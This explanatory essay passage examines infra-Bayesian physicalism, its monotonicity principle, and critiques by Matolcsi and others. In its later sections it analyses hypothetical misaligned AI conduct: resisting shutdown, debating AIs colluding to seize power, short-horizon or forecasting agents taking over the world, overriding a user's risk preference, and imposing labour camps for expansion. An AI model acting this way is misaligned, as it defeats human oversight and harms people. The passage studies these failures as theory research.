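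It is also unclear how much physicalism reduces the complexity penalty on hypotheses. Its hypotheses have no bridge rules, but they must specify how physical states depend on programs, and a simplicity prior penalizes that too. The penalty might be small if a general law covers every case. If a hypothesis had to specify separately that a particular piece of silicon depends on G, it would contain something very like a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel hold that their hypotheses carry no such penalty, but nobody can check this without the prior, which they had not yet defined.

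### Cartesian agents that model themselves

A Cartesian agent could perhaps learn about its own body as it learns about other objects. *The Problem with AIXI* imagines a scanner that reads the transistors of the machine running AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, and gives their states to the agent as extra observations. The agent could eventually learn in detail how its computations correlate with its hardware, but the essay argues that it still wouldn't recognize that damage or an upgrade could change its software. This is because AIXI assumes its policy is fixed whatever happens in the environment, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

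*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI, because it is more powerful than any environment among its hypotheses. One repair adds environments that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines with access to the same device. An AIXI that uses the oracle is no more powerful than these environments, so it can consider worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach, partly because a program could approximate such an agent better and better the longer it ran. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would treat its own improvement. There are also many suitable oracles, and none is standard so far.

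Wyeth and Hutter analyse a simpler repair, joint AIXI, which uses a single universal prior to predict its own actions along with its observations. Suppose its world only returns a reward equal to the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. If it rescales its predictions so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic world. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Their paper leaves physicalism out of its scope, so it doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

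A Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism by itself, but only if it is computable and has a lot of data. A selfish physicalist agent behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, and the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable prior. Specifying this particular prior requires the agent's source code, which AIXI lacks because it is uncomputable. A computable agent has source code, but one that scores 1,000 bits for intelligence needs at least 1,000 bits of it. Under a simplicity prior, such an agent gives physicalism a prior weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less, which the data would have to overcome.

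Kosoy and Appel admit that a highly intelligent physicalist agent gives Cartesian dualism a tiny prior weight, because translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the agent's code. The low weight that a Cartesian agent gives physicalism is therefore not in itself an argument for physicalism. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own code, so that including the code adds no length. This would put the two views on roughly equal terms for selfish agents.

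By the time of her conversation with Filan, Kosoy thought that some Cartesian agents might arrive at physicalism even without this adjustment. Her toy example was AIXI with access to a computer that can solve the halting problem. A short program on that computer could run AIXI, so AIXI would need only a short description to refer to itself. She still expected advantages from starting out as a physicalist. Even if there were none, she said, theorists would need physicalism to understand what such a Cartesian agent had come to believe.

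### When there really is a boundary

Where the Cartesian picture is correct, a physicalist agent ought to evaluate its policies as a Cartesian agent would. Kosoy and Appel test this by translating Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones. They start with an agent whose computer, if it has one, can run only the agent's own program. The only computations are G's responses to each history, so a computational universe is a policy. The physical states are the complete records of actions and observations. The translated hypothesis combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with the Cartesian belief, *W*, about which records each policy leads to.

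Suppose G opens or shuts a valve, reads a gauge as high or low, and then opens or shuts the valve again. It can face five histories: the empty one at the start, and four combinations of a first action and a reading. That gives 2⁵ = 32 policies. If the record is "open, high, shut", the universe has run G on two of the five histories, and α is the set of eight policies that agree with the record on those two. The selfish loss on elΓ then equals the Cartesian loss of the record. The bridge transform also allows smaller sets α, for which the universe runs G on other histories too. Since extra runs can only reduce this loss, they don't affect the worst case.

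Corollary 4.3 gives the general result:

(Br(Θ_W) ∩ ⊤C(π))(Lphys) = *W*(π; *L*)

Here Θ_W is the translated hypothesis, with the physical states dropped after the bridge transform. The left side is the physicalist score of policy π, and the right side is its worst expected loss under the Cartesian belief. The proof assumes that *W* is causal. In the simplest case, this means that a record has the same probability under any two policies that prescribe the same actions along it. The proof also assumes that any computer output *W* predicts is consistent with the policy. Together these assumptions prevent the agent from using the computer to simulate itself on anything but its actual past.

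Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with a general computer, provided the other programs are independent of G. The agent's belief about their outputs must not depend on its policy, and their outputs must not restrict the policies available to it. If the agent could simulate itself on the computer, a physicalist agent would expect to experience the simulations, but a Cartesian agent would not.

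The two scores can also differ when the world responds to what the agent would have done. Suppose that after G opens the valve, a predictor works out what G would do on a low reading, and makes the gauge read high only if G would shut the valve. A high reading then reveals G's response to a low one, so the universe has run G on both. Suppose the actual history has a loss of 8 and the simulated one a loss of 3. The Cartesian loss is 8, but the selfish physicalist loss is 3, because it is the minimum over all the histories that G has experienced. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact that unselfish agents should be able to avoid, for example with a loss that ignores simulated copies, but they left the details for later work.

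The corollaries show that physicalism reproduces ordinary Cartesian cases, as any replacement for the Cartesian picture must, but not that it does better in other cases. In the translated hypotheses, the physical world consists only of the agent's record, so the theorist has stipulated the boundary.

### The Cartesian assumptions that remain

Parts of the formalism still look Cartesian. The sets of actions and observations are fixed and finite, and G takes histories as inputs. The agent has to trust its memory and its computer, and it needs its own source code.

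*Embedded Agency* says that an agent that is part of its world has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Physicalism handles the last of these well. If an anvil crushes the agent's computer, the universe stops running G, and a physicalist hypothesis can describe this like any other event. Wyeth and Hutter explain that a Cartesian prior can also allow for the interaction to end, by letting the probabilities add up to less than 1. But a physicalist hypothesis can describe somebody rewriting the agent as well, after which the universe runs a different program.

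The fixed channels are less of a problem than they seem. In a Cartesian model they are part of the world, whereas here they are only the format of a program's inputs and outputs. The formalism doesn't specify where the program runs, which may be in several places or nowhere. So the agent's hypotheses no longer contain the boundary, but the definition of which program is the agent still does. This restricts the theory. If an engineer adds a microphone to a robot whose program accepts only images, the robot can't use the sound unless the engineer rewrites the program, and the rewritten program is no longer G.

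Ogren is too broad in listing embedded agency among the problems that physicalism handles by default. When Filan asked about self-improvement, Kosoy answered that theorists could begin to study it in the earlier infra-Bayesian theory, using an agent that has a computer to experiment on. She said much the same about games between agents that can read each other's code. The earlier theory also lets an agent be smaller than its world. Kosoy thinks physicalism is needed for questions that depend on the prior, such as bridge rules and what an agent should infer from its own existence.

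Assuming that the agent's memory and computer are reliable limits the guarantees but doesn't restore the boundary between agent and world. A physicalist hypothesis can still describe a universe that runs G with false memories or on a faulty computer. The fair rule only excludes those runs when judging a policy, so a theorem about learning would not cover them. Ogren accepts that formal guarantees need assumptions of this kind, and some such restriction is probably unavoidable. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

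The need for source code is more serious, because the code replaces the bridge rule. The agent can look for itself in a universe only because it already knows which program it is. This is an improvement for a program, which can get its own code by quining but can't get a bridge rule before it has observed anything. People have no copy of their own code, and it isn't obvious that a person corresponds to exactly one program. One critic wondered whether drinking alcohol switches a person to a different algorithm. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about one's own code as a topic for future research, and later added that quining might make it unnecessary.

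### Whether realization is an objective fact

The case of 2 + 2 suggested that the computations the universe runs depend on what an agent knows, although physicalism is supposed to avoid privileging the observer. Proposition 2.7 makes this worry precise by showing that if a hypothesis gives weight only to computational universes in some set *F*, every α in its bridge transform lies inside *F*.

Kosoy and Appel replied that an agent's knowledge is part of the physical world. Suppose Ada has checked whether 13,872,901,381 is prime and Ben has not. On Ada's hypothesis, the universe has run the test. If Ben knows that she checked, his hypothesis connects the state of her memory to the test's output, so on his hypothesis too the universe has run the test, although he doesn't know the result. If he has never heard of Ada, he leaves open whether the universe has run it. Even then their hypotheses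 don't contradict each other, because the 2021 bridge transform never implies that a program has not been run.

This reply has less force in a universe with nobody in it. Ada still has to count the test as settled there, and Ben doesn't. The disagreement may be harmless in practice, since a universe that doesn't run Ada's program normally has no influence on her choices.

An AI that is meant to share a person's loss function can still pursue different outcomes if the two disagree about which computations the universe runs. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem shows that two people with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Cartesian agents don't have the same prior, because each has a prior about its own observations. An AI under attack can therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its makers, who have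 the same evidence, do not.

Kosoy told Filan that she expected a version of the theorem to hold for physicalist agents in the same universe and to rule out failures of this kind. That would be a stronger result than the 2021 claim that hostile hypotheses only lose their overwhelming advantage. She had not proved it, and she and Appel had listed the objectivity of realization among the problems they did not necessarily know how to approach.

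## Copies, death and the rule that more computation is never worse

A Cartesian hypothesis always contains exactly one agent, because it describes that agent's stream of observations. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe, which may run no copies of G, one copy or many. The hypothesis may also leave the number of copies uncertain.

### How copies affect what the agent believes

Suppose G either pulls a lever or leaves it alone, and then sees a green room or a red one. G is selfish, with a loss of 0.1 for green and 0.8 for red. If the universe never runs G, the loss is also 0.8, the highest available. Consider three hypotheses.

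| Hypothesis | Loss if G pulls | Loss if G leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Single: the universe runs one copy of G, and only pulling leads to the green room | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Empty: the universe never runs G | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Crowded: whatever G does, one copy then sees green and another sees red | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If G gives even odds to Single and Empty, pulling the lever scores 0.45 and leaving it scores 0.8. With even odds on Single and Crowded, the scores are 0.1 and 0.45. Pulling scores 0.35 lower each time, and the whole difference comes from Single. If Empty had a probability of 0.999, pulling would still be better, by 0.0007. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can safely ignore a world that doesn't contain it, "more or less". The qualification matters for losses that depend directly on what G outputs, whether or not anything runs G.

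Crowded would also matter if G cared only about avoiding the effort of pulling levers, because its choice would then make as much difference under Crowded as under Single. Kosoy and Appel call losses that depend only on the agent's actions contrived, but a person who cares about keeping promises regardless of the consequences has something close to such a loss.

The agent's own existence thus counts as evidence that can outweigh a low prior. Suppose two theories of cosmic history disagree about the lever. On the fertile theory, which has a prior probability of 0.25, the universe certainly runs G and pulling leads to green. On the barren theory, which has a prior of 0.75, the universe runs G with probability 0.1 and pulling leads to red. Pulling scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.625. Leaving the lever scores 0.8 on the fertile theory and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 on the barren one, for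 a weighted average of 0.7475.

So G pulls, even though its prior favours the barren theory by three to one. The fertile theory contributes 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 in favour of pulling, and the barren theory contributes 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0525 against, a ratio of ten to three. A Bayesian would reach the same odds by multiplying each prior by the probability that G exists, but G does so without changing any probabilities.

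Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting more observers. A physicalist agent gives it more credit only up to a point. If each of a thousand planets has an independent 0.001 chance of running G, the chance that at least one does is about 0.63, so the theory has far more influence than a theory with one such planet. Once G is almost certain to run somewhere, further planets with identical copies add almost nothing.

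The agent also doesn't have to ask which copy it is. An earlier note by Kosoy showed why that question is awkward, using robots that remember their histories and toss a fair coin. Two-thirds of the robots remember heads if every robot that gets heads then duplicates itself, but only one-third do if the robots that get tails duplicate themselves instead. The apparent chance of heads therefore depends on what the robots do after the toss, which can't happen in an ordinary probabilistic environment. For Cartesian agents, Kosoy's remedy was a set of probabilities under which the average robot should do well, for any fixed way of weighting the copies. In the physicalist theory, if the universe runs G on both heads and tails, a policy specifies G's output for both.

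### How copies affect what the agent values

The manifest facts α specify whether physics determines an output, not how many times, so destroying one of two identical copies does not make things worse for the agent.

When copies have different histories, the selfish loss of Definition 3.1 is the smallest of their losses. If one copy has a loss of 0.2 and another 0.9, the selfish loss is 0.2, and it stays there whether the worse-off copy's loss falls to 0.3 or rises to 1. The agent would therefore give up nothing to help the worse-off copy, and would raise that copy's loss to 1 if doing so lowered the better-off copy's loss from 0.2 to 0.19.

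Under this rule, making more copies can also reduce an agent's expected loss. Suppose each copy independently has an even chance of a good afternoon, with a loss of 0.2, or a bad one, with a loss of 0.9. A single copy has an expected loss of 0.55. With two copies, both have a bad afternoon only a quarter of the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.375. With ten, it is about 0.2007. On average, five of the ten have a bad afternoon, but their losses count only if all ten have one.

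Kosoy and Appel hoped to apply this rule to cases with predictors, such as the valve example, where a better-off simulated copy determined the loss. If the predictor stops its simulations early, each simulated copy gets the worst possible continuation. That copy is then unlikely to be the best-off one, and so unlikely to determine the loss.

### Where the monotonicity principle comes from

The bridge transform limits the choice of loss, which makes it harder to count every copy by averaging or summing losses across copies. The transform's output is downward closed, so an agent that judges by the worst case will assume that extra computations are running if they would make things worse.

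Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. For any loss *L* on elΓ, define

Lmax(γ, α) = max over α′ ⊆ α with γ in α′ of *L*(γ, α′)

Lmax is the highest loss that the universe could reach by running more computations, with the outputs of all programs held fixed. The proposition states that *L* and Lmax have the same worst-case expectation under a downward-closed belief.

Lmax is never below *L*, because α is one of the sets α′, so its worst-case expectation is at least as high as that of *L*. To prove the reverse inequality, we can take any contribution in the belief and move the weight on each pair (γ, α) to the pair (γ, α′) with the highest loss. The result is still in the belief by downward closure. Its expectation of *L* equals the original contribution's expectation of Lmax, so the worst case for *L* is at least as high as the worst case for Lmax.

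Suppose a universe could contain one mind, which would suffer, and the agent's loss is 0.5 if the universe is empty and 1 if it runs the mind. Lmax for the empty universe is the larger of 0.5 and 1, so it is 1 for both universes. The agent therefore won't give up anything to keep the mind from existing. If the mind would be happy instead, with a loss of 0.2, Lmax is 0.5 for the empty universe and 0.2 for the one with the mind, the same as the original losses, so the agent still wants to create the mind.

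In this example, supposing a policy does not rule out the worst case. The fair rule constrains what G outputs, so if the mind's program is unrelated to G, the agent can suppose any policy and still consider it possible that the universe runs the mind.

Lmax never rises when the universe runs more computations, whatever *L* is. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the same of *L*, and call this the monotonicity principle. A programmer could still write a loss that violates the principle, but the agent would behave as if the programmer had written Lmax. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) makes the same point in terms of utility, saying that the agent can only act as if no event had negative value.

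### The red room and the green room

A reader of the 2021 post took the principle to set a baseline, to which the agent would then add its own values. Kosoy answered that it is only an inequality, and gave an example. A selfish agent has no memory and can have just two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. Leaving partial realization aside, the universe may run the agent on neither input, on red only, on green only or on both. The principle then requires that

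- *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red) and *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(green);
- *L*(red) ≥ *L*(both) and *L*(green) ≥ *L*(both).

Running neither must be the worst case and running both the best, allowing for ties. The agent may prefer either red or green to the other, by any margin.

An agent that hates red rooms might start from losses that break these rules. Applying Proposition 3.1 shows how it would behave.

| The universe runs the agent on | Original loss | Lmax |
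|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the original losses, adding a red room raises the loss by 0.4 if there is no green room and by 0.5 if there is one. In the last column, adding a red room makes no difference. The agent will still work to see green, but its aversion to red no longer affects its actions.

These comparisons hold γ fixed, so a loss may depend on γ in any way. A programmer could penalize G for outputting "create the suffering mind", whether or not the universe runs that mind. This loss obeys the principle because it depends only on G's output. But it would govern only G's own conduct, giving G no reason to stop somebody else from creating the mind. Kosoy thought the dependence on outputs did not change the picture qualitatively, which seems right for preferences about what the world contains.

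### What follows from the principle and what was a choice

The principle implies that, for a selfish agent, no outcome is worse than death if the outputs of all programs are held fixed. An additional copy of the agent never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel remark that this makes it harder to persuade a selfish agent to let anyone shut it down. For an unselfish agent, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding another world, causally cut off from this one, never makes things worse, however bad life there is.

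The principle that more computation is never worse does not imply the best-off rule. A sum over programs, the alternative Kosoy mentioned, also satisfies the principle as long as running a program never increases the total. For the copies with losses of 0.2 and 0.9, one could start from 2 and subtract 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, leaving 1.1. Improving the worse-off copy would then lower the total. Averaging the losses would violate the principle, because adding the second copy would raise the loss from 0.2 to 0.55.

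The choice of rule also affects how the agent values shutdown. Under the best-off rule, switching off the worse-off copy does not increase the loss, so a copy that is sure a better-off copy exists has no selfish reason to resist. Under the sum, switching it off raises the total loss from 1.1 to 1.2. The principle by itself implies that the death of any one copy is at best neutral, and the rule for combining copies determines when it is worse than neutral.

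### Kosoy and Appel's responses

Another reader asked how the theory could model people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she did not know. In the thread *Could you explain what the monotonicity principle is*, she listed possible answers, ordered roughly from "boring" to "weird". The first was that the framework is wrong. The second was that it is incomplete, and that some extension would remove monotonicity. The obvious extensions looked uglier to her, and she couldn't say without more research whether they would break anything important. The third was that people are not physicalist agents, so nobody should expect the framework to describe them, even if it is useful for AI.

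The 2021 post listed four responses, roughly in order of plausibility, and this idea came first. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but there was no evolutionary need for people to be perfect physicalists. People took many centuries to stop treating their minds as metaphysically special. If people are not perfect physicalists, theorists need an account of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. Such an agent might have to add a "theory of epiphenomena" to its physics to predict, for example, which of several copies it will experience being.

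This explains the mismatch with human preferences without showing that the preferences are mistaken. It also fits badly with a hope Kosoy expressed about a year later in a review of the original post, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where she called physicalism her best guess about the kind of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds converge to. If that guess is right and the principle is part of physicalism, people who reflected for long enough would stop minding whether anyone creates a life of misery. Most people would take that as evidence against the guess. Wanting a stranger not to suffer also doesn't obviously require thinking of one's own mind as special, so a lack of physicalism seems a poor explanation for that preference in particular.

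Kosoy and Appel next suggested that something is wrong with the formalism. They thought it could easily be repaired by building the agent's belief from the maximal points of the bridge transform, where as few computations as possible run. The agent could then conclude that a program is not running, and worst-case reasoning would no longer add suffering minds to an empty universe.

Kosoy and Appel did not adopt the repair because it gives up the refinement properties, so a more informative hypothesis could overturn a conclusion instead of narrowing it. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way, but did not prove it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the 2021 version, later used a related approach.

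A stranger suggestion is that an agent that seems to prefer death to a painful life may still obey the principle, but have a prior that is biased against believing in death. The agent has never died before, so if it is reasonably open-minded, it must give some probability to being wrong about what follows. If some of the possibilities are pleasant, death has a lower expected loss than the worst case. Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning covers unselfish agents.

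A numerical example shows how high the prior probability of a pleasant afterlife would have to be. Let the loss be 1 if death is the end, 0.9 for a life of severe pain and 0.2 for a pleasant afterlife. If the agent gives the afterlife a probability of *q*, dying has an expected loss of 1 − 0.8*q*, which is below 0.9 only if *q* is more than 0.125. So anyone who prefers death to severe pain would have to think a pleasant afterlife has more than a one in eight chance, and should lose that preference if they become convinced there is no such afterlife. But plenty of people who are sure that death is the end still think some lives are worse than death. The reinterpretation works even less well for unselfish preferences. Someone who is glad that a child who would have been miserable was never conceived need not believe that the child is happy somewhere else.

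The remaining response is to endorse the consequences. In support, a commenter on Kosoy's review offered an evolutionary explanation of why people sometimes prefer not to exist. On this account, evolution gave our ancestors intense aversions to situations that threatened their chances of reproducing. These aversions worked well enough where they evolved, but they can also make people averse to existence itself. The commenter argued that with unlimited computing power, evolution would have produced minds that never had such a preference, but did not claim much confidence in this. Even if the explanation is true, showing where a preference came from does not show that it is an error, since evolution also explains why parents love their children. An aversion to one's own pain also does not explain the wish that other people be spared theirs.

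Kosoy had not settled on an answer. In the review, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". In 2021, she and Appel had argued for studying monotonic agents anyway, because the work might lead to a natural extension that allowed other preferences, or at least clarify what such an extension had to achieve.

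### Transcartesian agents

Kosoy later worked out one way for an AI, which she called a transcartesian agent, to serve people who are not physicalists. Like any physicalist agent, it regards itself as one object among others, but it gives its user a special place by treating the user as Cartesian.

Each hypothesis also includes a map τ from every physical state *x* to the user's record of actions and observations in that state. The hypothesis may combine a computational universe γ with a state *x* only if γ agrees with the record, meaning that whenever τ(*x*) contains a history *h* followed by an action *a*, the user's program G₀ outputs *a* on *h* according to γ.

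The AI's loss is then a function of the user's record. It need not obey the monotonicity principle, because downward closure lets the agent shrink α but leaves *x* unchanged, and the user's record depends only on *x*. The loss can therefore be 0.5 for a record that ends today and 0.9 for one that continues through ten years of agony, and the AI will treat the second as worse.

But τ is a bridge rule for the user, and it brings back the penalty for complexity. The AI may come to believe that the user is in a simulation when a physicalist would think this very unlikely. Kosoy replies that the user would find the same hypothesis compelling, so the AI and the user would still agree. This reply works if the user reasons like a Cartesian agent with a similar prior. But both could still be wrong, and hostile simulators could then mislead the AI in the way that physicalism was meant to prevent.

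A loss on the user's record also has the familiar problem of leaving out people the user never meets. Kosoy allows a hybrid loss that depends on both the record and the pair (γ, α), but it must be monotonic in (γ, α), so a user who wants no stranger to suffer out of sight could express that wish only through the record, where the stranger doesn't appear. She adds that the scheme extends to users with hidden rewards, which might cover such a stranger. The bridge rule would then have to locate both the user's senses and the hidden facts in the physical world.

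### How badly an AI with such a loss would behave

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the principle would do if nobody found a way around it. They imagined an AI that has somehow learned its user's loss, which is defined on the histories of a cellular automaton. The AI acts on the physicalist version of that loss, given in Definition 3.3. They argued that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best for the user, and named two kinds of exception.

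In one scenario, the AI must choose between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. It would choose the future, although the user would prefer destruction. Kosoy and Appel reply that if these are the only options, something must have gone terribly wrong already. But the difference in preferences also affects choices between risks, long before that point. Suppose the user's loss is 0 for a good future, 0.5 for an empty one and 1 for a terrible one. The AI assigns the empty future a loss of 1, the worst possible.

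| Plan | Chances | User's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% good, 10% terrible | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Careful | 85% good, 15% empty | 0.075 | 0.15 |

The user prefers the careful plan, but the AI carries out the bold one. Nothing has gone wrong yet when it chooses, and either plan would probably lead to a good future. It is hard to say how often real choices look like this, but they can arise without a prior catastrophe.

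The other exception arises if the AI creates several disconnected worlds, at least one of them good and some bad. Kosoy and Appel thought that an AI would usually have no incentive to do this, but they noted one case where it would, a compromise among several users. The AI might make a separate world to suit each user, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob. The AI would count this arrangement as far better than it is. Even without an incentive, an AI may create bad worlds through indifference, because if it runs vast numbers of simulations for some other purpose, it has no reason to check them for misery.

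They cautioned that they might have overlooked other failures. They also suggested that the problems might be milder for methods in which the AI doesn't learn the user's loss at all, such as training it to imitate people. Kosoy later came to nearly the opposite view, and argued that methods of this kind become vastly less safe when the AI is a physicalist. She gave three examples:

- One safety proposal is to make an AI care little about the distant future, so that it has no use for dangerous long-term plans. For a physicalist agent, this means caring mainly that the universe runs its program on certain short histories. It doesn't matter when that happens, so the agent could take over the world first and run those histories afterwards.
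- In a debate between two AIs, one side's gain is supposed to be the other's loss. If *L* and −*L* both obey the monotonicity principle, then running more computations can neither raise nor lower *L*, so neither debater cares what the universe runs. Debaters that do care can't be true opponents. They would do better to seize power together and then run each program on the input "I won the debate".
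- An AI that wants its forecasts or imitations to be accurate could likewise take control and run itself on inputs that show it getting everything right.

All three strategies exploit the fact that a run counts wherever it happens and that unwelcome runs elsewhere don't offset it. Kosoy concluded that using physicalism to defend against hostile simulations would do more harm than good for most methods, and that the AI would need to learn its users' values, as in PreDCA.

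But PreDCA faces the same difficulty when it infers a person's values. By Proposition 3.1, a person's behaviour gets the same intelligence score under a candidate loss as under its monotonic counterpart. If someone gave up a comfortable life to prevent others from being brought into a miserable existence, no candidate loss would let the AI conclude that the person valued preventing misery for its own sake. The AI would have to find some other goal that the sacrifice served, or treat it as a mistake.

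## The objection that the rule makes suffering free of cost

Kosoy and Appel thought that a monotonic AI would do little damage in practice. David Matolcsi, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for about three months with Kosoy as his mentor, was not reassured. In April 2023 he described an agent that is offered a deal in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. Matolcsi argued that a physicalist agent would accept, and so would many other agents that reason from the worst case. His argument starts from a view about copies that many people find plausible, and it does not use the bridge transform.

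### Why one more victim adds almost nothing

Matolcsi doubts that running a perfect simulation of a person in agony on two computers is twice as bad as running it on one. If it were, a computer that checked its work by doing every step twice would cause twice the harm of one that didn't, and it is hard to say how thicker wires would affect the harm. He has much the same doubt about biological clones who share all their memories and suffer in exactly the same way. He therefore assumes that the badness of torturing *n* identical copies grows more slowly than *n*. It might stop growing after the first copy, or grow as the logarithm or the square root of *n*.

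The other premise is that the agent assumes the worst about places it has not observed. Writers on infra-Bayesianism often describe the worst case as the work of an adversary called Murphy, who makes everything as bad as the laws of the world permit. The agent learns those laws by observation. If the chair in its room stays in one piece, some law presumably stops Murphy from breaking it, and the agent has no reason to break it either. But the agent has never seen the inside of a quark, so Matolcsi's agent assumes that such places are full of every kind of suffering, including countless copies of the person it might torture. It does not assume that they contain anything good, such as children eating ice cream.

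Let *f*(*n*) be the loss from *n* identical victims, *M* the largest number that could be hidden, and *c* the amount by which the ice cream lowers the loss. Refusing the deal has a worst-case loss of *f*(*M*), and accepting it has a worst-case loss of *f*(*M* + 1) − *c*. The agent accepts if

*f*(*M* + 1) − *f*(*M*) < *c*.

Suppose *f*(*n*) is 1,000 × log₂(1 + *n*) and *c* is 0.01. Going from no victims to one adds 1,000 to the loss, which is 100,000 times what the ice cream is worth. Going from a million victims to a million and one adds only about 0.0014, so the agent takes the deal. Other ways of counting give different results:

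| Loss from *n* copies | Added by the first copy | Added after a million copies | Choice with a million hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × *n* | 1,000 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| 1,000 × √*n* | 1,000 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 1,000 × log₂(1 + *n*) | 1,000 | 0.0014 | Accept |
| 1,000 if there are any copies | 1,000 | 0 | Accept |

With the square root, the agent accepts once *M* exceeds 2.5 billion, and *M* will easily exceed that if the agent assumes the worst about the inside of every quark.

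The argument needs the weight of each additional copy to shrink towards zero. If the first copy counted in full and every later copy counted half, another victim would always add 500 and the agent would refuse. The argument also needs a limit on either the number of hidden copies or the total badness. With a logarithm and no limit on *M*, both options have an infinite worst-case loss, so the rule doesn't favour either.

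Discounting copies does not by itself make the deal attractive. Suppose an agent believes that the universe already contains a million copies of the torture and a million of the ice cream, and discounts both by the logarithm. The torture then adds 0.0014 and the ice cream subtracts about 0.000000014, so the torture still outweighs the ice cream by 100,000 to one. The deal becomes attractive only when the agent assumes hidden torture but no hidden ice cream. Matolcsi admits he is confused about ethics in a universe that might be infinite, where every theory that adds up good and bad runs into trouble. He objects that infra-Bayesianism adds this asymmetry to the existing problems.

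### Why the theory cannot simply count every copy

Under linear counting, a new victim adds the same 1,000 no matter how many others there are, so the hidden copies cancel out of the comparison. Matolcsi grants that this would block his argument. He still thinks a good decision theory should work for people who discount copies, and he takes the failure here as a sign of a serious weakness.

Kosoy and Appel can't answer the objection this way, because losses in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* ignore repeated runs. In the last row of the table, for example, a second identical victim adds nothing to the loss. To count copies, they would have to change the domain of every loss function, and with it their account of what an agent can value.

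Nor would it help to distinguish the new victim from the hidden ones by including his surroundings in the computation. For losses that depend only on what the universe runs, the monotonicity principle gives

*L*(torture and ice cream) ≤ *L*(ice cream) < *L*(neither).

The first step holds because running more computations can't raise the loss, and the second holds because the ice cream is good. So if the ice cream is worth having, it is still worth having when the torture comes with it, whatever computation the torture consists of.

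### How far worst-case reasoning is to blame

Matolcsi argued more broadly that infra-Bayesianism itself is at fault, since the principle follows from worst-case reasoning and a reasonable view about copies. Kosoy replied that it follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because doing so gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties under refinement. She conjectured that those properties are important for learning, but said nobody yet knew whether they were necessary.

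She is right that a further assumption is involved. An infra-Bayesian agent finds the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses. Suppose it gives probability *p* to a hypothesis on which there are no hidden victims, and the rest to one on which there may be a million. With the logarithmic loss, accepting the deal adds about

1,000*p* + 0.0014(1 − *p*)

to the expected loss, before subtracting 0.01 for the ice cream. The agent refuses if *p* is more than about 1 in 117,000. It can therefore reason from the worst case, discount copies and still turn the deal down, provided it gives a little weight to a world without hidden torture. A physicalist agent of the 2021 kind has no such hypothesis available, because the bridge transform allows extra computations under all of them.

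Matolcsi's claim is therefore too strong as a claim about infra-Bayesianism in general, but much of his objection still stands. Nothing the agent observes will distinguish the two hypotheses in the example, so *p* depends entirely on the prior. The hypothesis that gives the agent a reason to save the victim must also include a definite claim about the inside of quarks. If a hypothesis doesn't describe a part of the world the agent cares about, the agent expects the worst there. This weakens one supposed attraction of infra-Bayesianism, that hypotheses can leave most of the world undescribed.

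In her reply, Kosoy did not dispute the objection's main point, that the 2021 agent would take the deal. She explained why the theory contains the assumption that leads to this result, but her explanation rests on a conjecture about learning. If the conjecture is false, a physicalist can drop the assumption, as the 2025 revision does. If it is true, learning well may conflict with caring whether people suffer, which would be a much more serious problem for the theory than a badly chosen definition.

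Kosoy also suggested that transcartesian agents might offer a way around the principle. She was proposing directions for research, and stressed that she was not calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that came to her mind. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought her reckless, but it doesn't bear on whether the theory describes values correctly.

### Suffering as a means

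Two months earlier, Matolcsi had published a longer and mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. The best defence of the principle he had heard from Kosoy was that if the universe within reach is finite, an AI that fills a region with misery can't use that region for happiness, so it would have little reason to create misery.

Matolcsi answered that suffering can also be useful. An AI might force everyone on Earth into labour camps if this let it launch its probes slightly sooner. The probes would then reach more of the universe before its expansion put the rest out of range, and the AI could fill the extra territory with happy lives billions of years later. By the opportunity-cost argument, a monotonic AI would count as a loss only the happiness that people on Earth would otherwise have had, and one additional galaxy could make up for that many times over. A utilitarian who gives full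 weight to suffering might accept some version of this trade-off too, but would at least have to count the misery in the camps.

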